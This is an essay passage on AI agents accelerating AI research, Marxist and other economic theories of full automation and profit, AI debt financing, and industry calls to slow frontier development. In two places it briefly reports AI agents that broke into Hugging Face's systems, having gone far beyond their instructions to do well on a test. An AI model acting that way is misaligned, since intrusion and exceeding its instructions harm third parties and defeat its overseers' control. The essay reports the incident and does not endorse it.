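Direct evidence has begun to replace some of these guesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents completed research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

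Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that some of the improvement may reflect which tasks people chose to hand over. It also reports that the researchers responsible for the main training run of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers who worked on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all of their central ideas. Several researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce work that needs close checking.

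The pattern fits the model in Cunningham and Shetty's *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), in which agents quickly make all the improvements they can and then stop until a better AI model can make harder ones. It also fits *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, in which agents did much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open questions. But the limit is moving. According to Cunningham and colleagues, when Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the models released in 2025 did better half the time, and one tested in April 2026 did better 64 per cent of the time. One OpenAI researcher told the company that they had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

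More work by agents doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 days' work per researcher every working day, 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. This acceleration is small compared with the growth in agents' work. Most of that growth is too recent to show up in finished models, so the figures for 2027 will be more informative.

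It is also hard to separate the agents' contribution from that of computing power. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, when its researchers were using agents more and had more computing power. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

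OpenAI's staff seem to agree. When the company asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answers were 30 per cent of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its people. If those losses would hurt research equally and σ is 1, computing has a weight of about 0.6 in research and labour about 0.4. Using those weights in Davidson and Houlden's model, with their other values unchanged, lowers the median returns from 1.2 to just under 1. The calculation is rough and probably underestimates labour's weight, because agents would do some of the missing colleagues' work, but it shows that a small change in assumptions can move the estimate across the threshold of 1.

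### Permission as an input

Research also needs people's consent. Local opposition in the United States helped to stop at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion in three years. The laboratories have slowed themselves down too. After AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused some of its training while it improved security, and its researchers moved towards safety work. In September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

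The power of such objections depends partly on σ. If computing and labour are complements, anyone who can delay chips, electricity or building permits, including a planning committee in Virginia, can delay the intelligence explosion. If labour can replace computing, the software loop could continue inside existing data centres, and blocking new ones would have much less effect. Only people with authority over the laboratory itself, such as its managers, its staff or a regulator, could then stop it. A materialist who wants society to have leverage over AI therefore has a practical interest in the value of σ.

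### Measurements that would decide it

These disagreements are about quantities, not about whether matter or mind makes history. AI companies could measure most of these quantities but publish few of them. The most useful one to know is the rate at which software becomes more efficient at a fixed task. *Efficiency vs Capability* calculates that knowing this rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing all its other inputs would remove 24 per cent. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten.

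| Measurement | Result that favours an explosion | Result that favours a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency at a fixed task | Efficiency doubles faster than research effort | It doubles more slowly |
| Output of teams with randomly assigned amounts of labour and computing | Extra labour helps a lot on the same chips | Extra labour helps little without more chips |
| Gain in research productivity from each point of capability | About 15 per cent or more, and not falling | Well below that, and not rising |
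| Share of research tasks and central ideas that come from AI | Both keep rising | AI carries out more tasks but the ideas stay human |

Randomly assigning computing power to teams would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives, such as varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. To estimate the share of tasks that AI has automated, researchers could use Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which lists more than sixty tasks and scores each from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. Anthropic has a finer list of 378 categories, weighted by staff time, but has published only the totals.

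A crash, a war or a law might also create an experiment that no company would choose to run, by stopping the supply of chips from growing for two years while AI did most of the research. Laboratories could then make progress only through better software. If progress kept accelerating, that would show that intelligence can replace much of its own material base. If it nearly stopped, that would show that the growing supply of chips had contributed more to earlier progress than the researchers, human or artificial.

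## Whether capitalism would drive, block or outlive full automation

Investors pay for AI laboratories' chips because they expect a profit. Marx argued that machines undermine profit as they replace workers. If he was right, capitalism could start full automation but not survive it. His arithmetic has a serious flaw, but much of his view of who would gain and lose doesn't depend on that arithmetic.

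### The Fragment on Machines

The argument begins in a passage of about twenty pages in *Grundrisse* (Marx, 1973), the English edition of Marx's notebooks from 1857 and 1858. Later readers named the passage the Fragment on Machines. In it Marx imagines a factory whose machines form one automatic system while the workers mostly stand beside it and watch. Output then depends less on hours worked than on the science built into the machines. Marx calls this shared knowledge the "general intellect", a term that fits language models more closely than the factories of his time.

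For Marx, a commodity's value is the labour time that a society normally needs to produce it. If a machine cuts the time needed to make a shirt from ten hours to one, the shirt is just as warm but has a tenth of the value. Marx saw a contradiction here. Angry Bear's *Capital itself is the moving contradiction* quotes him as writing that capital "presses to reduce labour time to a minimum" while keeping labour time as the "sole measure and source of wealth". Once people's direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, he wrote, labour time "ceases and must cease to be its measure". He expected production for exchange to break down, leaving people with free time to develop their abilities.

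Heinrich argues in *The 'Fragment on Machines'* that Marx's Fragment rests on misconceptions he had overcome by the time he wrote *Capital*. Suppose a worker's ten-hour day includes six hours that cover his wages and four that go to his employer. If machines make food and clothing cheaper, three hours may cover the same standard of living, leaving seven for the employer. Capital then grows by saving labour, which involves no contradiction. *Marx against Marx* similarly criticises the Fragment for focusing too much on machinery and therefore treating labour and value too narrowly.

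Heinrich's point holds as long as there are workers. But an employer can get at most ten hours of labor from a worker in a ten-hour day, and none from a worker he has dismissed.

### Profit with fewer workers

Marx worked out what this means for profit in *Capital Vol. III*, which Engels published from Marx's drafts in 1894. Machines and materials pass on only the value that went into making them. Workers add new value, and surplus value is the part they don't receive as wages. The rate of profit is surplus value divided by everything the owner has invested.

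| Machinery | Wages | Surplus value | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £100 | £100 | 50% |
| £300 | £50 | £50 | 14% |
| £300 | £50 | £150 | 43% |
| £400 | £0 | £0 | 0% |

Between the first row and the second, the owner triples his machinery and dismisses half his workers. In the third row, people work as many hours as in the first, since wages and surplus again total £200, but cheaper goods have halved the cost of employing them. Profit almost recovers. In the last row nobody works, so there is no surplus value.

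The apparent way out in the third row has a limit. Workers who add £200 of new value can't yield more than £200 of surplus, even if they are paid nothing, so the rate of profit can't exceed 67 per cent on £300 of machinery or 10 per cent on £2,000.

However, machines get cheaper too. If better methods cut the cost of the £300 of machinery to £100, profit in the third row rises to 100 per cent. Marx knew this, and in *Capital Vol. III Part III* he asked why profit had not fallen faster. He concluded that counteracting influences reduce his law to a tendency. Heinrich rejects the law, as Reading Capital's *Chapter 13* notes, because he thinks Marx never showed that the value of machinery must rise faster than surplus value. With chips, for example, the price of a calculation keeps falling while companies keep buying more calculations, and we can't tell from Marx's theory which effect will be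 larger.

### Okishio's theorem

Owners install machines to raise their profits, but Marx argued that competition then makes the rate of profit fall. The first firm to use a machine undersells its rivals and does well. Then the rivals copy it, the price drops, and everyone is left with a lower rate of profit than before.

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that, under fairly ordinary conditions, new production methods can't leave the general rate of profit lower once prices have settled. The conditions are that firms adopt a new method only when it cuts their costs at current prices, and that workers' pay buys the same goods as before.

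In an economy that produces only grain, a farm might grow 100 tonnes by using 40 tonnes as seed and fodder and paying its workers another 40. The remaining 20 tonnes are a profit of 25 per cent. A new method needs 60 tonnes of seed and fodder but only 15 of wages. The farmer adopts it because it cuts his costs from 80 tonnes to 75. His profit rises to 33 per cent, even though seed and fodder, which used to equal the wage bill, are now four times as large. With many goods the proof is harder, because every price changes, but the profit rate still rises.

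Profit can still fall if workers win higher pay, but then the cause is the higher pay rather than the machines. Profit can also fall relative to what owners have already spent. A company that paid $30,000 for a chip earns little on that money if a better chip makes it nearly worthless in three years. Some Marxists, notably Andrew Kliman, defend the law by measuring profit against what owners originally paid. That measure would matter to anyone who has lent money against AI chips, though the company that buys the better chip may be doing very well.

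### Dmitriev's machines

Okishio's model still includes workers, but the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev had already imagined an economy without them in 1898. He showed that if machines produced everything, including more machines, their owners could still make a profit.

Suppose 100 robots can keep one another in repair for a year, mine what they need and build ten more. Their owner starts the year with 100 robots and ends it with 110, a profit of 10 per cent. This rate is the same whatever a robot costs, because the same price applies to both numbers. If he would rather have a yacht, the robots can build that instead of ten more robots. He gets richer even though nobody has done any work and surplus value is therefore zero.

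John von Neumann, whose remark about a singularity Ulam recorded, published a more general model in 1937. In this model, goods are used to produce other goods, and the workers' food is an input like fuel. In equilibrium, the interest rate equals the fastest rate at which the economy can expand. The mathematics works equally well if the food is removed.

A Marxist can reply that an economy without labour contains no value by definition. That is true, but then we can no longer use surplus value to predict whether owners will make money, which was the theory's purpose. Profit from robots has a material limit. When ore or electricity runs short, each extra robot adds less than the last, and income shifts to whoever owns the mines and the land.

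### What survives without the labour theory of value

Marx's prediction that capitalism will eliminate its own profits through automation depends on the labour theory of value. Without that theory, he can still claim that competition forces firms to mechanise, that owners keep what the machines produce, and that easily replaced workers have little bargaining power. The contradiction in the Fragment also remains if it is restated in terms of income. Most people have a claim on what society produces only because someone pays them to work, so if machines do the work, society becomes richer while those people lose their claim.

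It is less clear whether we should still call this exploitation. In 1982 the economist John Roemer proposed a test that doesn't involve labour time. A group is exploited by the rest of society if leaving with an equal share per head of all productive property would make the group better off and the rest worse off. By this test, someone who has never worked is exploited if a few owners hold all the robots.

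Erik Olin Wright, who with Levine had criticised Cohen, thought that an exploiter must also need the other person's effort. He contrasted South Africa, where white settlers depended on African labour, with North America, where settlers wanted the land but didn't need the labour of the people living on it. On Wright's definition, full automation would end exploitation, but it could lead to something worse, because owners who no longer needed workers' effort would lose that reason to keep them alive.

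### Could a machine be a worker?

In *Inhuman Power*, Steinhoff and his two co-authors keep Marx's theory of value and ask whether a general AI might itself count as labour power.

Marx thought that animals and machines lack what makes human labour special. A bee builds by instinct, whereas even a bad architect plans the building in his head first and could have planned a different one. An artificial general intelligence would have this flexibility by definition, so Marx's distinction is a poor reason for denying that it could do the same kind of labour.

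Ability alone wouldn't make an AI a wage worker, though. Marx's wage worker owns his labour power and has to sell it to live. A company that owns an AI is more like a slaveholder, who buys the worker instead of hiring him. To be a wage worker, the AI would have to own itself and earn the money for its electricity and repairs. The three authors take this possibility seriously. Machines could then create surplus value for firms and spend their wages on spare parts, and capital could become the independent agent that Land thinks it has always been, with no need for humanity.

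The philosopher George Caffentzis denies that machines can create value, however capable they become. In a 1997 essay he accepts that a computer could in principle do any work that follows rules, so his argument can't rest on human skill. He argues instead that people's labour creates value because they can refuse to do it, which a machine can't.

Caffentzis adds that automated industries get their profits from workers elsewhere. Suppose a robot factory and a sewing workshop each have £200 invested in them, and the workshop's staff produce £100 of surplus value. Investors move their money towards the higher return, so prices adjust until both businesses earn 25 per cent. The robot factory then earns £50 without employing anyone, all of it from the workshop. This resembles Hornborg's argument about cheap labour abroad, but it is hard to reconcile with Dmitriev's robots, which would produce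 their surplus even if every workshop in the world closed.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because an AI that owned itself could presumably refuse to work, and would then meet Caffentzis's condition too. There is little sign of this yet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July went far beyond their instructions to do well on a test, which is nearly the opposite of refusing to work. If Dmitriev is right, the owner's profit doesn't depend on whether AI counts as labour power or as means of production. The classification matters more to someone like Villarreal, who hopes machines will side with workers.

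### Wages when computing power can do any job

Some economists now reach conclusions close to Marx's by a different method. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, machines take over all the bottleneck work. People may still do some of the supplementary work, even though machines could do it, because the computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) summarizes this more bluntly, saying that most of what people do for a living isn't important enough to be worth replacing.

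In the long run, output in Restrepo's model is the sum of what computing power and people contribute. Suppose 100 people produce one unit each and computing power produces another 100, so labour gets half of all income. If computing power then grows a hundredfold, output rises from 200 to 10,100 and labour's share falls to about 1 per cent, though each worker still earns one unit. That wage equals what the computing power needed to replace the worker could produce elsewhere. Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labour's share approaches zero.

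The distribution of income then depends on who owns the computing power. If the 100 people own it equally, each receives 101 units, only one of which is wages. If ten of them own all of it, they receive 1,001 each and the other ninety receive one each. Marx would recognise that result, except that the owners' income grows without limit instead of undermining itself.

People whom the machines displace could become poorer even if they can still trade with each other as they did before. They would need land, tools and electricity to do so, and owners of computing power would be bidding for the same things. Similarly, in Brenner's account, peasants could ignore the market only as long as they held their fields.

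Restrepo's results describe an end point. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) observe in *Discussion* that his predictions are about a world with abundant computing power as well as AGI. The years before that could look quite different.

### Customers without wages

A firm that replaces its staff with machines loses few customers, because most of its customers work elsewhere. If every firm does this, the customers lose their wages too. Many people conclude that capitalism can't automate fully, because nobody would be left to buy the goods.

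The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky rejected this conclusion in 1905. He argued that machines could replace every worker but one, and that capital would go on expanding without any shortage of demand. Owners would buy whatever luxuries they wanted, and they would buy machines from each other to make more machines. Rosa Luxemburg, like other Marxists of the time, thought that production for its own sake was absurd. It may well be, but such an economy can still sell what it produces, and Dmitriev's robots can go on building robots as long as somebody wants more of them.

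Reaching full automation is harder. Suppose workers lose £100 of wages in a year and owners spend only £60 more. Firms then have £40 of goods they can't sell, so they cut back, and more people lose their jobs. The government could fill the gap with pensions, as in Moravec's plan, or the owners could fill it by investing. They are now investing on an enormous scale, which is one reason demand has held up.

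Low wages may be a bigger obstacle to full automation than missing customers. In *Capital*, Marx noted that English boat owners sometimes used women instead of horses to haul canal boats, because the women cost less to keep. If a machine can do a job for £8 an hour and a worker costs £12, the employer buys the machine. But if the dismissed workers bid wages in other jobs down to £7, it isn't worth automating those jobs. Automation under capitalism could therefore go most of the way and then stall, leaving millions of people doing work that machines could do, but at a higher cost.

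That would not prevent an intelligence explosion. AI researchers are among the most expensive workers in the world, so the incentive to replace workers is strongest in AI research, the work that Good's argument depends on machines doing.

### Jobs and debt so far

The evidence on employment is mixed, and the best of it is dated. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported on American payroll records. Since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment among older workers in the same occupations had held steady. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish records up to 2024 and found essentially no effect of chatbots on pay or hours. Both studies predate agents that can work unaided for hours, so they don't show what is happening now.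 They suggest that firms stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, and unemployment figures could miss much of that change.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Bonds are a large part of that financing. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice last year's total and about 8 per cent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts their exposure at more than $4 trillion when other commitments are included, some of them off their balance sheets.

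"Circular" means that suppliers finance their own customers. When Anthropic went public, it also sold $26 billion of shares privately. The buyers included the chip and memory makers Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, according to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on chips. Both companies gain if the laboratory's customers eventually pay enough, but otherwise the chipmaker loses its investment and its best customer at the same time.

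Present relations of production have so far mostly sped up the technology. It is hard to think of another arrangement that would have put so much money into data centres so quickly on the basis of a forecast. The debt also makes it expensive to stop. Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion on computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. If the payments fell evenly over ten years, the $107 billion it raised in November would cover about fourteen months. A company in that position needs new products to sell, whatever its researchers think of the risks.

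The financing of AI shows some signs of strain. The Bank of England thinks that AI investment may be helping to push up real interest rates around the world, which would make the expansion itself more expensive to fund. Some private lenders have become choosier about data centres. But the shares of Anthropic sold easily, and Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that falls of 4 to 6 per cent in the main share indices over three months had spread little to other markets. A lack of finance could halt the expansion, but it hasn't. Even if it did, the laboratories would still have the chips they had already bought, and whether the halt would stop the software loop depends on σ.

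### Racers who ask for a speed limit

Marxists usually say that competition forces firms to race whether or not their managers want to. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, likewise says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

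On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that companies must slow down. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and asked companies in democratic countries, and then governments, to coordinate. He did not propose to stop training models. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

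*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Marx recorded a case that comes close to an answer. In 1863, 26 Staffordshire pottery firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit children's working hours. They deplored the long hours but said competition made it impossible for manufacturers to end them by agreement. Wedgwood did not go bankrupt after Parliament brought the potteries under the Factory Acts the following year.

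The potters' case suggests that the two readings are less opposed than they sound, since competition can force each firm to race while the state can still halt the race. The state also helps to keep the firms competing. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that antitrust enforcers might not let companies coordinate a slowdown. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that they shouldn't, since costly rules would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. That may be true, and Brenner would add that firms protected from rivals innovate less, which is usually an objection to cartels but is what supporters of a slowdown want. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that market incentives are driving the race and concludes that somebody other than Amodei should set the pace.

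Whether rivals race or pause depends partly on how large the prize is, or how large they think it is. The New Indian Express describes a model of a race between two rivals, and a made-up example shows how such a race works. Suppose two laboratories would each get 4 if both paused and 2 if both raced. If only one raced, it would get 3 and the other would get 0. A laboratory then does better by pausing if it is more than two-thirds sure the other will pause too, so inspections that raise its confidence could end the race. If the prize for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is better whatever the other laboratory does, and inspections can't help unless someone also punishes cheating. Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and people who believe that are in the second situation.

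The companies' actions since September are better evidence than their statements. By late November Anthropic had put off training its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It had also moved more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety, and it now waits 14 days before using a new model to research the next one's capabilities. These steps are hard to explain if competition leaves firms no choice at all. But they are small concessions by a company that was ahead and had just raised $107 billion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He hopes good practice at a leading company will raise standards at the others. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On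 Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company has to race to lead, which makes its rivals race too.

Amodei also wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before a model could build its own successor without human involvement. The laboratory in the earlier example completes 40 cycles of three months each in ten years. If a wait simply lengthened each cycle, the laboratory would complete about 35 with Anthropic's 14-day wait and 20 with a 90-day wait. Any fixed wait would also rule out an asymptote, though growth could still be very fast. The law would bind only companies that a government can inspect, and The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions.
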